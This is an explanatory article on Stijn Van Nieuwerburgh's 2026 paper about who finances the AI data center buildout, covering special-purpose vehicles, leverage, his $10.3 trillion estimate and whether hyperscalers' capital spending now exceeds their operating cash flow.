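# AI investment beyond its sponsors' cash flow: the argument of Van Nieuwerburgh's 2026 Brookings paper

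## The paper, its claim and the terms it uses

*Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate and finance at Columbia Business School, examines who pays for the data centers that run AI. He projects that in 2026 the capital expenditure of five large technology companies will, for the first time, exceed the cash their businesses generate. He argues that landlords, lenders and other outside investors are therefore supplying a growing share of the money.

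A data center is a building full of computers, and those that train and run AI models need specialized chips, a great deal of electricity and elaborate cooling. A single large campus can cost more than $8 billion. The big cloud companies used to own most of their data centers and pay for them out of the profits of their other businesses. The five in the paper are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to spend more than $800 billion together in 2026. His "first time" refers to a full year. It had already happened for a single quarter, the third of 2025, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

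The argument comes apart into four premises:

1. The investment is very large. Van Nieuwerburgh's September estimate is about $10.3 trillion in the United States over 2025–2032.
2. It exceeds the cash flow of the sponsors, meaning the companies whose demand for computing power the data centers serve.
3. Outsiders fill the gap, increasingly through leases, joint ventures and loans to separate companies that each own one project. These arrangements load more debt onto a data center than a large technology company carries on its own books.
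4. The arrangements make the risk harder to see without removing it. In Van Nieuwerburgh's words, they "transform rather than eliminate risk."

If all four hold, weaker-than-expected AI demand could cause losses for many investors who do not appear in the technology companies' accounts.

Construction pipelines and company accounts can show roughly how large the investment and the cash shortfall are. The claims about debt and visibility are harder to check because they depend on contracts, many of which are private. A cash shortfall alone also doesn't explain why a technology company with a good credit rating would use a separate project company, since selling more of its own bonds would be less complicated. The argument needs another reason for that choice.

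Van Nieuwerburgh's explanation for the companies' use of outside money has little to do with running out of cash. In the paper's first draft, from March 2026, he wrote that the investment exceeds what even the largest firms can "comfortably" fund without affecting their debt levels, their share price or their freedom of action. An article from Columbia Business School on that draft says more bluntly that the companies can't, or don't want to, pay for everything themselves. If companies use outside money only because they lack cash, the practice should fade when their cash flow catches up, but it could outlast the shortfall if they use it to keep debt out of their accounts.

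### Who takes part

The report's recurring characters are easiest to tell apart by what each one owes or owns.

A *hyperscaler* is one of the largest cloud and computing companies, here the five just named. Hyperscalers are usually the tenants in these deals. All five have investment-grade credit ratings, which means rating agencies consider them unlikely to default. Lenders will finance a building for decades based on such a tenant's promise to pay rent.

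An *AI lab*, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, develops frontier AI models and rents most of its computing power. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh noted that many such firms have no public credit rating and could not support large infrastructure loans on their own. They instead contract with hyperscalers, "effectively renting their balance sheet strength and creditworthiness." That description is already becoming outdated. *美国AI投资热潮下的“内贷危机”* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), describes a $63 billion financing from October in which a new project company is to buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic without a hyperscaler as intermediary. Broadcom supports the equipment's resale value for the senior lenders, so the deal still relies on a larger company's credit.

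*Developers* find the land, arrange the power connection and put up the building. *Landlords* own it afterwards and collect the rent. One firm may do both. Landlords include infrastructure funds, private equity firms and real estate investment trusts (REITs), companies that hold property and pay out most of the income to shareholders.

*Lenders* provide most of the money for a typical project. Some are banks, and others are private credit funds, which make loans that do not trade on public markets. Lenders can also pool loans or lease payments and sell claims on the pool to investors, which is called securitization. Many of the funds get their money from savers with no obvious connection to AI. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, reported for Axios that Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters the industry is raising money from pension funds and sovereign wealth funds.

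### The financial terms, in one small company

Harbor Cloud is an invented company that rents out computing power. In one year its customers pay it $150 million, and it pays $50 million for staff, electricity, interest and taxes. The remaining $100 million is its *operating cash flow*. Harbor then spends $100 million on buildings and chips. Money spent on assets like these, which last for years, is *capital expenditure*, or *capex*. *Free cash flow* is operating cash flow minus capex, so Harbor's is zero.

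After this spending, Harbor owns assets worth $400 million. It owes lenders $80 million, which is its *debt*. The other $320 million is *equity*, the part that belongs to shareholders. Harbor must repay its debt on schedule however business goes, while shareholders get whatever is left and so take the first losses. *Leverage* is the share of the assets financed with debt, here $80 million of $400 million, or 20 percent.

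Now Harbor wants one more data center, for $100 million. If it had bought this one in the same year, its capex would have been $200 million and its free cash flow minus $100 million. It needs *outside financing*, which it can get in two obvious ways. Harbor can borrow the $100 million itself, or an outside investor can set up a *special-purpose vehicle* (SPV), a legally separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. The investor puts in $10 million, the SPV borrows $90 million and builds the data center, and Harbor rents it.

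| | Assets ($ million) | Debt ($ million) | Equity ($ million) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor before the new data center | 400 | 80 | 320 | 20% |
| Harbor, if it borrows itself | 500 | 180 | 320 | 36% |
| Harbor, if it rents from the SPV | 400 | 80 | 320 | 20% |
| The SPV | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Harbor and the SPV together | 500 | 170 | 330 | 34% |

The 90 percent in the SPV's row is *asset-level leverage*, which is the debt secured on a project divided by the project's value. It excludes the tenant's own debt. Harbor's leverage is still 20 percent, assuming accounting rules keep its rent commitment off its balance sheet. But the two companies together owe nearly as much as Harbor would have owed if it had borrowed directly.

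The way the building is financed determines who bears a loss and how easily an outsider could have known that beforehand. Suppose demand disappoints, Harbor no longer needs the building, and it would sell for only $80 million, a loss of $20 million. If Harbor had borrowed the money itself, its shareholders would absorb the loss out of $320 million of equity, and the lenders could still collect from the whole company. If the SPV had borrowed it and Harbor were free to leave, the outside investor would lose its entire $10 million and the lenders would lose the other $10 million. If Harbor had promised to make up for a low sale price, it would bear some of the loss, even though its balance sheet never showed the SPV's debt.

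Harbor's numbers are small, but its ratios are realistic. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that leverage on data center buildings and their power infrastructure is often 70 to 80 percent, and he calculated about 90 percent for Hyperion, a very large project whose tenant is Meta.

### One dollar, out and back

A pension fund puts a dollar into a private credit fund, which lends it to an SPV. The SPV spends it on construction, perhaps on concrete or a transformer, but probably not on a chip. Van Nieuwerburgh observed in March that outside debt mostly pays for buildings and power, while hyperscalers spend much of their own money on the computing equipment inside, although lenders have begun to finance chips too.

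When the data center opens, the hyperscaler moves in and starts paying rent. It may use the computers for its own products or sell time on them to an AI lab, which sells subscriptions and metered access to its models. A law firm, for example, might pay the lab to use a model. The lab pays some of that money to the hyperscaler for computing power, and the hyperscaler pays some of it to the SPV as rent. The SPV pays the credit fund interest and gradually repays the loan, and the credit fund passes the money back to the pension fund.

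*Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes the middle of this loop. The hyperscaler typically holds a minority stake in the project, commits to a long lease or to buying its capacity, and may add guarantees. It thereby replaces a large upfront payment with years of operating expenses and keeps most of the debt off its balance sheet. The BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing."

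Cautious lenders take part in the loop because the hyperscaler owes rent under its lease whether or not the law firm renews its subscription. As long as the lease or a guarantee binds the hyperscaler, the lender depends mainly on Microsoft or Meta, and only indirectly on AI. But this protection is weaker than it looks if the hyperscaler's own finances depend on the same AI customers. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in the March draft that hyperscalers are exposed to a small number of large AI developers, so a fall in demand could reach many landlords and lenders at once.

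### The versions of the paper

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) had already described a move in AI financing "from cash flows to debt" in a January BIS bulletin, *Financing the AI boom*. Van Nieuwerburgh's contribution is to put the size of the buildout, the contracts and the risks into one account.

He presented that account on 19 March 2026 in a Princeton webinar, Markus' Academy's *Stijin Van Nieuwerburgh on AI Data Centers* (2026). The March draft is dated 20 March. A second draft, dated 4 September, went to the fall conference of the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity, held on 24 and 25 September. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs this conference series and journal twice a year. On 5 October Van Nieuwerburgh reissued the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) as working paper 35865.

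The March and September drafts differ enough that a figure from the paper means little without its date. In March Van Nieuwerburgh assumed as much as 200 gigawatts (GW) of new US data center capacity, at a cost of $8.2 trillion, or about 2.8 percent of GDP a year. In September he assumed less capacity by 2032, 183 GW, but included spending on a further 118 GW due for completion later, for a total of $10.3 trillion, or 3.63 percent of GDP a year. He also made the central claim stronger. The March draft has the passage about what firms can comfortably fund and describes capex as taking a growing share of operating cash flow. The September draft adds that capex will overtake operating cash flow in 2026. Press coverage from the spring therefore describes a smaller buildout and a weaker claim.

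None of these is the final version. Brookings publishes finished papers several months after each conference, together with comments from the discussants, the economists it invites to respond to each paper. Those from the fall 2025 conference are dated 19 June 2026, so on a similar timetable the published responses to this paper would appear in mid-2027. In March Van Nieuwerburgh called for better mapping of exposures, and he has since turned to that subject himself. *Clouds of Credit* (Van Nieuwerburgh and Su, 2026), which the NBER released on 16 November, maps "the Financial Web Behind AI Compute", according to its subtitle.

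### What Van Nieuwerburgh does not claim

Van Nieuwerburgh does not call AI a bubble, a market in which prices are too high to be justified by any income the assets could plausibly earn. Jan Eberly, who co-edits the Brookings series, stressed this when introducing him on its podcast in October, and added that bubbles are notoriously hard to judge. 许 (Xu) records the exchange in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, a Chinese-language report with a translated transcript. Van Nieuwerburgh also does not think the money is wasted. He told Columbia Business School that even if a wave of projects failed, these could still be "important, productive investments."

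Van Nieuwerburgh also stops short of calling the risk systemic, which would mean that losses could spread from firm to firm until the financial system stopped working properly. In March he wrote that it would be "premature" to conclude this in the sense associated with past credit booms, and by 许's account he still thought so in October. The September draft, quoted for Reuters by Schneider (2026), has a similar reservation: the developments "do not imply that financial distress is imminent," although uncertain demand and high leverage create "meaningful downside risk." The Reuters headline, *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, is much stronger than the draft's wording.

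Van Nieuwerburgh has been gloomier in conversation than on paper. "Sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply," he told reporters, according to Brown, and he expects prices to collapse afterwards, as in other real estate cycles. Speaking to Schneider and others, he compared the opacity of the SPVs to the subprime mortgage crisis. These remarks do not contradict the more cautious drafts, because data center prices can collapse, and ruin some owners and lenders, without bringing down a bank. On the podcast he asked whether a bust would resemble 2001, when technology shares crashed but the banks survived, or 2008, when the banks were damaged and credit became scarce across the economy. He said nobody yet has the measurements to tell.

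## How the $10.3 trillion estimate is built

Most of the estimate is simple arithmetic. Van Nieuwerburgh works out the cost of a single campus and scales that up to the capacity he expects developers to build in the United States. He then allows for rising costs and for early spending on campuses that will open after 2032.

### One campus

The model campus trains AI models and draws 200 megawatts (MW) of electricity, as much in a year as about 170,000 average American households use. It costs $8.2 billion in both the March and the September draft:

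| Part | Cost ($ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Data center facility | 2.2 | 27% |
| Substations, transmission and grid connection | 0.4 | 5% |
| Computing equipment | 5.6 | 68% |
| Whole campus | 8.2 | 100% |

The facility figure is $11 million for each of the campus's 200 MW. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated the equipment cost in two ways. In *Data Centers*, the slides for his March webinar, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) assumed that AI hardware would take up 70 percent of the campus's capacity and cost $40 million per MW, which gives 200 × 0.7 × $40 million, or $5.6 billion. About 70 percent of this money buys servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI. Networking takes 15 percent and data storage 7 percent.

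In September he started from the power supply. Cooling and other overheads use a sixth of the 200 MW, which leaves about 167 MW for the computers. A current NVIDIA rack, a cabinet with 72 GPUs, draws roughly 142 kilowatts, so the campus can power about 1,170 racks. At $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and the remaining equipment brings the total to $5.6 billion again.

The September method is better because it relies on the price and power draw of a real product. The March result depends heavily on AI hardware filling only 70 percent of the campus. If AI hardware filled the whole campus at the same price, the equipment would cost $8 billion and the campus $10.6 billion.

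Five such campuses make a gigawatt, so a gigawatt costs $41 billion.

### From $41 billion to $10.3 trillion

In September Van Nieuwerburgh applied the $41 billion price to the 183 GW due by 2032 and the 118 GW due later, and assumed that this price would rise by 4 percent a year from its 2025 level. He explained this in the October podcast interview that 许超 published in translation. At that rate, costs in 2032 are 32 percent above those of 2025. Assuming for simplicity that developers finish the same amount of capacity every year from 2025 to 2032, the average cost is 15 percent above the 2025 level.

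| Step | Calculation | Running total ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 183 GW at 2025 costs | 183 × $41 billion | 7.5 |
| Cost growth of 4 percent a year | 7.5 × 1.15 | 8.6 |
| Spending by 2032 on the later 118 GW | the remaining 1.7 | 10.3 |

Multiplying capacity by cost therefore accounts for almost three-quarters of the estimate, and assumptions about prices and timing account for the rest. The last row is the remainder, so it needs a check. At early-2030s prices, 118 GW would cost about $6.1 trillion, and $1.7 trillion is a little over a quarter of that. This share is plausible because buildings and power connections make up about a third of a campus's cost, and developers pay for them before anyone installs the chips. The remainder would fit if, at the end of 2032, most of the later campuses had buildings and power connections but few computers.

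An even schedule is probably too simple, since construction is still speeding up. If completions grow by the same amount each year, more of the 183 GW is finished in the expensive later years, which raises its total cost to about $9 trillion. The remainder shrinks to $1.3 trillion, or about a fifth of the cost of the later campuses.

The total also assumes that nearly every planned gigawatt will cost as much as one at a training campus full of the newest chips. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh took his 200 GW from records of announced and planned data centers of all kinds, kept by the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. Some of those will store files or run ordinary business software on cheaper machines. He did not subtract anything for them, so the March total is more of an upper estimate than a central one.

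### The share of GDP, and what changed after March

Spread over eight years, $10.3 trillion is about $1.29 trillion a year. That is 3.63 percent of GDP if GDP averages about $35.5 trillion. An International Monetary Fund forecast put US GDP at $30.5 trillion for 2025, according to a chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, *AI Capex Demands Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025). GDP would reach the required average if it grew slightly more than 4 percent a year, including inflation.

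Faster growth does not change the share much, because an extra percentage point of growth has only a few years to compound and raises average GDP over the period by less than 4 percent. In the interview, Van Nieuwerburgh said that the share falls to about 3.5 percent with 5 percent growth (3 percent inflation plus 2 percent real growth). He put it at about 3 percent if AI raises real growth to 4 percent, although simple division gives a figure closer to 3.3 percent.

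The cost assumption matters more. Without any cost growth, the same capacity would come to roughly $8.8 trillion, or 3.1 percent of GDP.

The March calculation was simpler. Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied 200 GW by $41 billion, got $8.2 trillion, and divided it by eight years of GDP growing at 5 percent, which gave 2.8 percent. The $2.1 trillion difference between the drafts breaks down approximately as follows:

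- 17 GW less capacity by 2032 takes away $0.7 trillion.
- Cost growth adds $1.1 trillion.
- Early spending on campuses due after 2032 adds $1.7 trillion.

Including cost growth partly corrects Van Nieuwerburgh's March estimate, which compared spending at fixed prices with a GDP that grew with inflation and so understated spending's share of GDP. With 4 percent cost growth, the March buildout would already have come to about 3.2 percent of GDP. The early spending on later campuses, by contrast, adds projects that he had not counted before.

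The two capacity figures may not cover the same projects either. The March slides listed 51 GW in operation, 36 GW under construction and 200 GW planned, but the $8.2 trillion covered only the planned capacity. At the same price per gigawatt, the 36 GW would have added about $1.5 trillion, some of which the builders had already spent.

### Earlier investment booms

Van Nieuwerburgh compares AI with the building of earlier American networks, several of which ended in financial crashes. His figures for them changed between March and October:

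| Boom | Average share of GDP, March draft | Average share of GDP, October interview |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | not included | 0.66% |
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.2% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | 1.1% (1950s) |
| Telecoms and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.1% |
| AI (2025–2032) | 2.8% | 3.63% |

The changes are large, though some of them come from the choice of years. Electrification's share falls by more than half, and telecoms' share rises by more than a third. AI ranks first and railroads second in both columns.

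He said in September that the AI buildout is 50 percent larger than the railroads, according to Brown. That matches the March railroad figure of 2.4 percent, since the AI figure of 3.63 percent is about one and a half times as large. Compared with the newer railroad figure of 2.2 percent, AI is 65 percent larger.

In the interview he warned that researchers did not measure all the historical booms in the same way, and that some of the data are very old. Railroad investment exceeded 4 percent of GDP in some years. The railroad figures also leave out locomotives and rolling stock, so they are probably somewhat too low.

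Leaving locomotives out of the railroad figure weakens the comparison more than he suggests. Trains are roughly equivalent to a data center's computers, since both are equipment that runs on the infrastructure, and computers are two-thirds of the AI total. Buildings and power connections alone would come to about 1.2 percent of GDP a year, which is close to his October figures for highways and telecoms but only about half of the railroad figure. An estimate of how much money AI needs should include the chips, because somebody has to pay for them. But AI's lead over the railroads as a construction project is much less certain than its lead in total spending.

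Measured over the whole boom, the railroads took more of the economy's resources than AI would. Twenty years of railroad investment at 2.2 percent of GDP add up to 44 percent of one year's GDP, while eight years of AI investment at 3.63 percent add up to 29 percent. The yearly rate is more useful for the paper's argument because it shows how much money investors have to find each year.

### Will developers build it all?

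Completing 183 GW would mean building more than three and a half times the capacity operating in March. An even pace would add about 23 GW a year, nearly half of the March total. The finished campuses would use as much electricity as 156 million average households, more than the United States has.

Power is the most obvious limit. In March Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that access to electricity, more than land or network connections, determines where developers can build, and that grid capacity and permits can take several years. The average wait for a grid connection is four years, according to his slides, so developers would normally need to apply by the end of 2028 for a campus due at the end of 2032. Some generate their own power on site to avoid the queue. 第一财经 recently cited the International Energy Agency on full grids and slow approvals in several regions, and the property firm CBRE on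 power shortages that delay North American projects.

The slides also include a forecast that US data centers' electricity use will grow 15 percent a year from 2025 to 2030, which fits poorly with the pipeline. If capacity grew at that rate until 2032, it would rise from 51 GW to about 136 GW. That addition of 85 GW is less than half of the 183 GW and would cost about $4 trillion, not counting spending on later campuses. The forecast may be too low, as electricity forecasts for a fast-growing industry can be, but if it is right, the $10.3 trillion estimate is unreliable.

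Chips are another limit. With today's racks, 183 GW of training campuses would need about 77 million GPUs. Their supply depends on a few specialized companies, such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and a shortage at any one of them can delay the opening of finished buildings. Van Nieuwerburgh accepted in March that the expansion "may not fully materialize" because of such constraints. He added that this would make existing data centers more valuable but hurt investors who had counted on new ones opening on time.

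Unlike a cancellation, a delay moves spending past 2032, so the yearly share of GDP falls while the total cost stays the same or rises with prices. Delays or cancellations would have to cut spending through 2032 by about 40 percent, to $6.2 trillion, before AI's share fell to the railroads' 2.2 percent of GDP. The low electricity forecast would put AI's share below that level.

### Why count megawatts when computing gets cheaper?

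Aaron Klein, the Brookings economist who interviewed Van Nieuwerburgh for the podcast, asked why a data center should cost more every year when computing has been getting cheaper for decades.

Van Nieuwerburgh measures data centers by the electricity they draw, and a better chip performs more calculations with the same electricity. A campus full of new chips can therefore do far more work than an older one of the same size and still cost as much or more. This is a good partial explanation of why better chips need not lower the price per megawatt. It does not settle how many megawatts customers will want, because the same improvement lets them do a fixed amount of work with fewer megawatts.

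He bases this on the rebound effect, also called the Jevons paradox. When something becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that their total spending rises. With AI, labs train larger models and users ask more questions. The March slides include a developer's boast that the use cases for AI are "12 miles long and growing."

Whether the effect is strong enough depends on how much use grows. If the price of a calculation halves, customers spend the same as before if they run twice as many, 50% more if they run three times as many, and 25% less if they run only 1.5 times as many.

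Recent figures favor Van Nieuwerburgh's argument. According to 第一财经, the OECD found that quality-adjusted prices for text models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Yet Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier. This is consistent with the rebound effect, although one fast-growing company is weak evidence for the whole market and may have taken customers from its competitors.

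He is less confident when he lists the risks. His March slides include large gains in chip efficiency among the developments that could make data centers obsolete, along with small models that run on phones and other local devices. The March draft has a similar warning about work moving to local devices. The rebound effect also can't be used to derive the March capacity figure of 183, which he based on builders' plans. The argument about cheaper computing explains why those plans could be reasonable, but it does not show that customers will pay the $3.7 trillion a year that, by the September paper's estimate, would give investors a 10 percent return.

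### Other estimates

Most of the well-known forecasts are global, so they can't be compared directly with a figure for the United States. MUFG's chart shows two forecasts from the consulting firm McKinsey for AI data centers worldwide, a baseline and a faster scenario. The Reuters columnist Dolan makes clear that Morgan Stanley's $2.9 trillion forecast, which Van Nieuwerburgh cites, is also global.

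| Estimate | Area | Period | Total ($ trillion) | Average per year ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September | United States | 2025–2032 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| McKinsey, baseline | World | 2025–2030 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| McKinsey, faster scenario | World | 2025–2030 | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| Morgan Stanley | World | 2025–2028 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States alone to spend as much per year as McKinsey projects for the whole world in its faster scenario. His forecast covers two more years, when spending is probably high, which explains some of the gap. The global forecasts also date from 2025 and already look low. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put worldwide spending on AI data centers at almost $1 trillion in 2026, more than the yearly average in either McKinsey's baseline or Morgan Stanley's forecast.

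Goldman Sachs said that estimates of $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years were prominent in market commentary, and stressed that such figures depend heavily on assumptions about the physical buildout. At Van Nieuwerburgh's yearly average, investment over five years would total $6.4 trillion, in the upper half of that range.

Estimates for 2026 are the best test of the claim that AI investment is very large, because they depend least on distant plans. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters, or about 2 percent of US GDP. According to Yicai (第一财经), Goldman Sachs forecast in August that AI investment inside the United States would be $581 billion, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Either share exceeds the average for every boom in Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison except the railroads, so his claim about size does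 not depend on the full $10.3 trillion.

If US spending in 2025 and 2026 together comes to about $1.1 trillion, investors would have to spend an average of about $1.5 trillion a year, or 4 percent of GDP, from 2027 through 2032 to reach the full $10.3 trillion. That is more than twice the 2026 level.

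## When capital spending passes operating cash flow

Van Nieuwerburgh bases his second premise, that the investment exceeds the sponsors' cash flow, on the accounts of five companies. In the September draft, he puts the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, an increase of about a third a year. He projects that it will roughly double in 2026 to more than $800 billion, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow.

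These totals overlap only partly with the $10.3 trillion estimate, because they cover the whole world and include some spending that has little to do with AI but still requires cash. Amazon's $220 billion plan for 2026 also pays for robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

### Epoch AI's crossing date

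Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used company filings to compare quarterly capex and operating cash flow for the same five companies. It fitted a constant growth rate to each series from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

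At those rates the ratio of capex to operating cash flow grows by a factor of 1.70 ÷ 1.23, or 1.38, every year. That is a rise of 38 percent. Harbor Cloud, the invented company with $100 million of operating cash flow and $100 million of capex, starts exactly at the crossing:

| | Operating cash flow ($ million) | Capex ($ million) | Ratio | Shortfall ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
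| After one year | 123 | 170 | 138% | 47 |
| After two years | 151 | 289 | 191% | 138 |

After two years, Harbor's shortfall is almost as large as its operating cash flow. Even if a company spent only half of its operating cash flow on capex at the start, its capex would pass its operating cash flow in a little over two years.

Epoch AI describes these as simple extrapolations. If the cash flow trend starts earlier, as far back as the beginning of 2022, the crossing falls somewhere between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter. A bigger weakness is the assumption that operating cash flow keeps growing at 23 percent however much the companies build. If the new data centers earn good money, that growth should speed up.

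New York Fed economists had written on the bank's blog that capex first exceeded operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2025, a year earlier. They probably counted capex more broadly, because Alphabet and Meta alone had about $35 billion left after cash capex in that quarter.

### The third quarter of 2026

The five companies have since reported results for the quarter that Epoch AI's trend pointed to. Oracle's quarter ended on 31 August and the others' on 30 September.

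| | Operating cash flow ($ billion) | Capex ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) | Capex as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | 179% |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 121% |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 106% |
| Oracle | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 123% |
| Microsoft | about 64 | about 45 | +18.6 | about 70% |
| All five | about 204 | about 236 | −31.5 | about 115% |

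The free cash flow figures for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese round-up of the results. Amazon's capex comes from 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, and adding it to Amazon's free cash flow gives the company's operating cash flow. The same calculation gives Oracle's operating cash flow, using the figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026).

Microsoft's row is less exact because its $45.2 billion of capex includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases but require little cash at signing. Treating all of the capex as cash gives an operating cash flow of $63.8 billion and a ratio of 71 percent. The true ratio is probably slightly lower.

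Capex exceeded operating cash flow by about 15 percent, so Epoch AI's date was right, but its trend lines understated how fast capex was outgrowing cash flow. At the four companies other than Oracle, cash capex rose 108 percent in a year and operating cash flow only 10.4 percent, according to *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网. The ratio of capex to operating cash flow therefore rose 88 percent, more than twice Epoch AI's rate.

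Amazon accounts for the whole combined shortfall. The other four together had about $2 billion left over, because Microsoft's surplus was slightly larger than the deficits of Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI had also extended the trends company by company, with mixed success:

| | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trend | What happened | Latest capex plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | Still in deficit | $90–95 billion in the year to May 2027 |
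| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | In deficit | $220 billion in 2026, "significantly" more in 2027 |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Crossed in the second quarter of 2026 | $195–205 billion in 2026, more in 2027 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | In deficit in the third quarter of 2026 | $135–145 billion in 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Still in surplus | $170 billion in 2026 |

Amazon's free cash flow over the previous twelve months was $1.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). By September it had fallen to minus $42.4 billion, even though operating cash flow had grown 29 percent to $168.3 billion (Amazon, 2026). Amazon's business is generating more cash than ever, but its capital spending has grown much faster.

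Alphabet's capital spending passed its operating cash flow three quarters early, and higher capex was only part of the reason. Rijo (2026) analyzes the company's cash flow statement in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Capex more than doubled from a year earlier, while operating cash flow fell 13 percent even though operating income rose 30 percent. Alphabet had $17.4 billion tied up in items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and unsold equipment, which probably includes the AI chips it now sells to other companies. 王 also cites a $5.2 billion European Union fine. Without the $17.4 billion, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Some of that money should come back when customers pay, so a single quarter exaggerates Alphabet's problem. Its shortfall over the first nine months of 2026 was only about $5 billion.

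Meta took $9.9 billion in legal charges during the quarter. If it paid even 25% of that in cash, the payment would account for its whole deficit. Meta also counts principal repayments on finance leases as capex, which makes its ratio slightly higher than it would be under Epoch AI's method.

Customer prepayments probably make Oracle's figures look better than they otherwise would. Its operating cash flow for the quarter was $23.1 billion, more than its revenue of $19.3 billion, and a company can't ordinarily collect more from its customers than it sells to them. *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's report on Oracle's call with analysts, describes new contracts under which customers pay in advance or supply their own hardware. With the operating cash flow it had a year earlier, about $8.1 billion, Oracle would have fallen short of its capital spending by about $20 billion instead of $5.4 billion. Prepayments from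 AI labs would still be partly outside money, because the labs lose money and depend on their own investors.

### Will the whole year show a shortfall?

Van Nieuwerburgh's claim is about the full year, for which the evidence is more evenly balanced. Alphabet's capital spending will probably exceed its operating cash flow by $9 billion to $19 billion in 2026, if that cash flow grows as fast in the last quarter as it did in the first nine months. Amazon's shortfall over the latest twelve months is $42.4 billion. But if Microsoft kept up its third-quarter surplus for a whole year, the total would be $74 billion, enough to cover both shortfalls. The combined result would then depend on Meta and Oracle, and could be a small surplus or a small shortfall.

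The deficit may also be smaller in the fourth quarter than in the third. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies other than Oracle have spent just over $515 billion so far this year, against plans of $720–740 billion. That leaves roughly $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as the $210 billion they spent in the third, but Amazon collects a lot of cash around the holidays. A smaller deficit in January's results would therefore be weak evidence of the trend.

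Professional forecasters disagree within the same narrow range. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a London research firm expected capex to take up nearly all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow that year. S&P Global Ratings, a credit rating agency, expects a shortfall, but for a group that also includes SpaceX. Van Nieuwerburgh may be wrong about 2026 by a few percent, but that would probably delay the first full year of shortfall by only one year, since Amazon and Alphabet both plan to spend more in 2027.

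### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio of capex to operating cash flow does not show how much money a company has to raise, which depends on several other payments:

**outside money needed = capex + dividends + share buybacks + debt falling due − operating cash flow − cash drawn from reserves**

In a buyback, a company returns cash to shareholders by buying their shares. Buybacks and dividends both come out of the cash left after capex, so a company with a ratio below 100 percent may still need to borrow. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release reports $10.2 billion of dividends and buybacks for the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft's free cash flow covered them and left $8.4 billion, so it needed no outside money unless it had more than that in debt to repay.

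A company with enough cash and investments in reserve can run a deficit for years without raising outside money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* notes that the hyperscalers generally hold large reserves. Oracle has less cash than its big rivals, a lower credit rating and $125 billion of debt, according to 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). A deficit of $5.4 billion is therefore more serious for Oracle than one of $9.1 billion is for Alphabet.

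The formula also excludes most leased assets, because a tenant's rent is an operating cost. Suppose Harbor, which already spends $100 million on capex, wants a second $100 million data center in the same year. Buying it would double Harbor's ratio to 200 percent. Renting it for $10 million a year would cut operating cash flow to $90 million and raise the ratio only to 111 percent.

Epoch AI leaves out finance leases because it compares cash received with cash paid. That is the right choice for finding out when companies run short of cash, but it understates how much they are adding to their data centers. Leaving out leases can also understate capex growth in one quarter and overstate it in the next. 财联社 reports in *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) that Microsoft's cash payments for property and equipment grew faster than its total capex in the third quarter, partly because finance leases made up less of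 the total.

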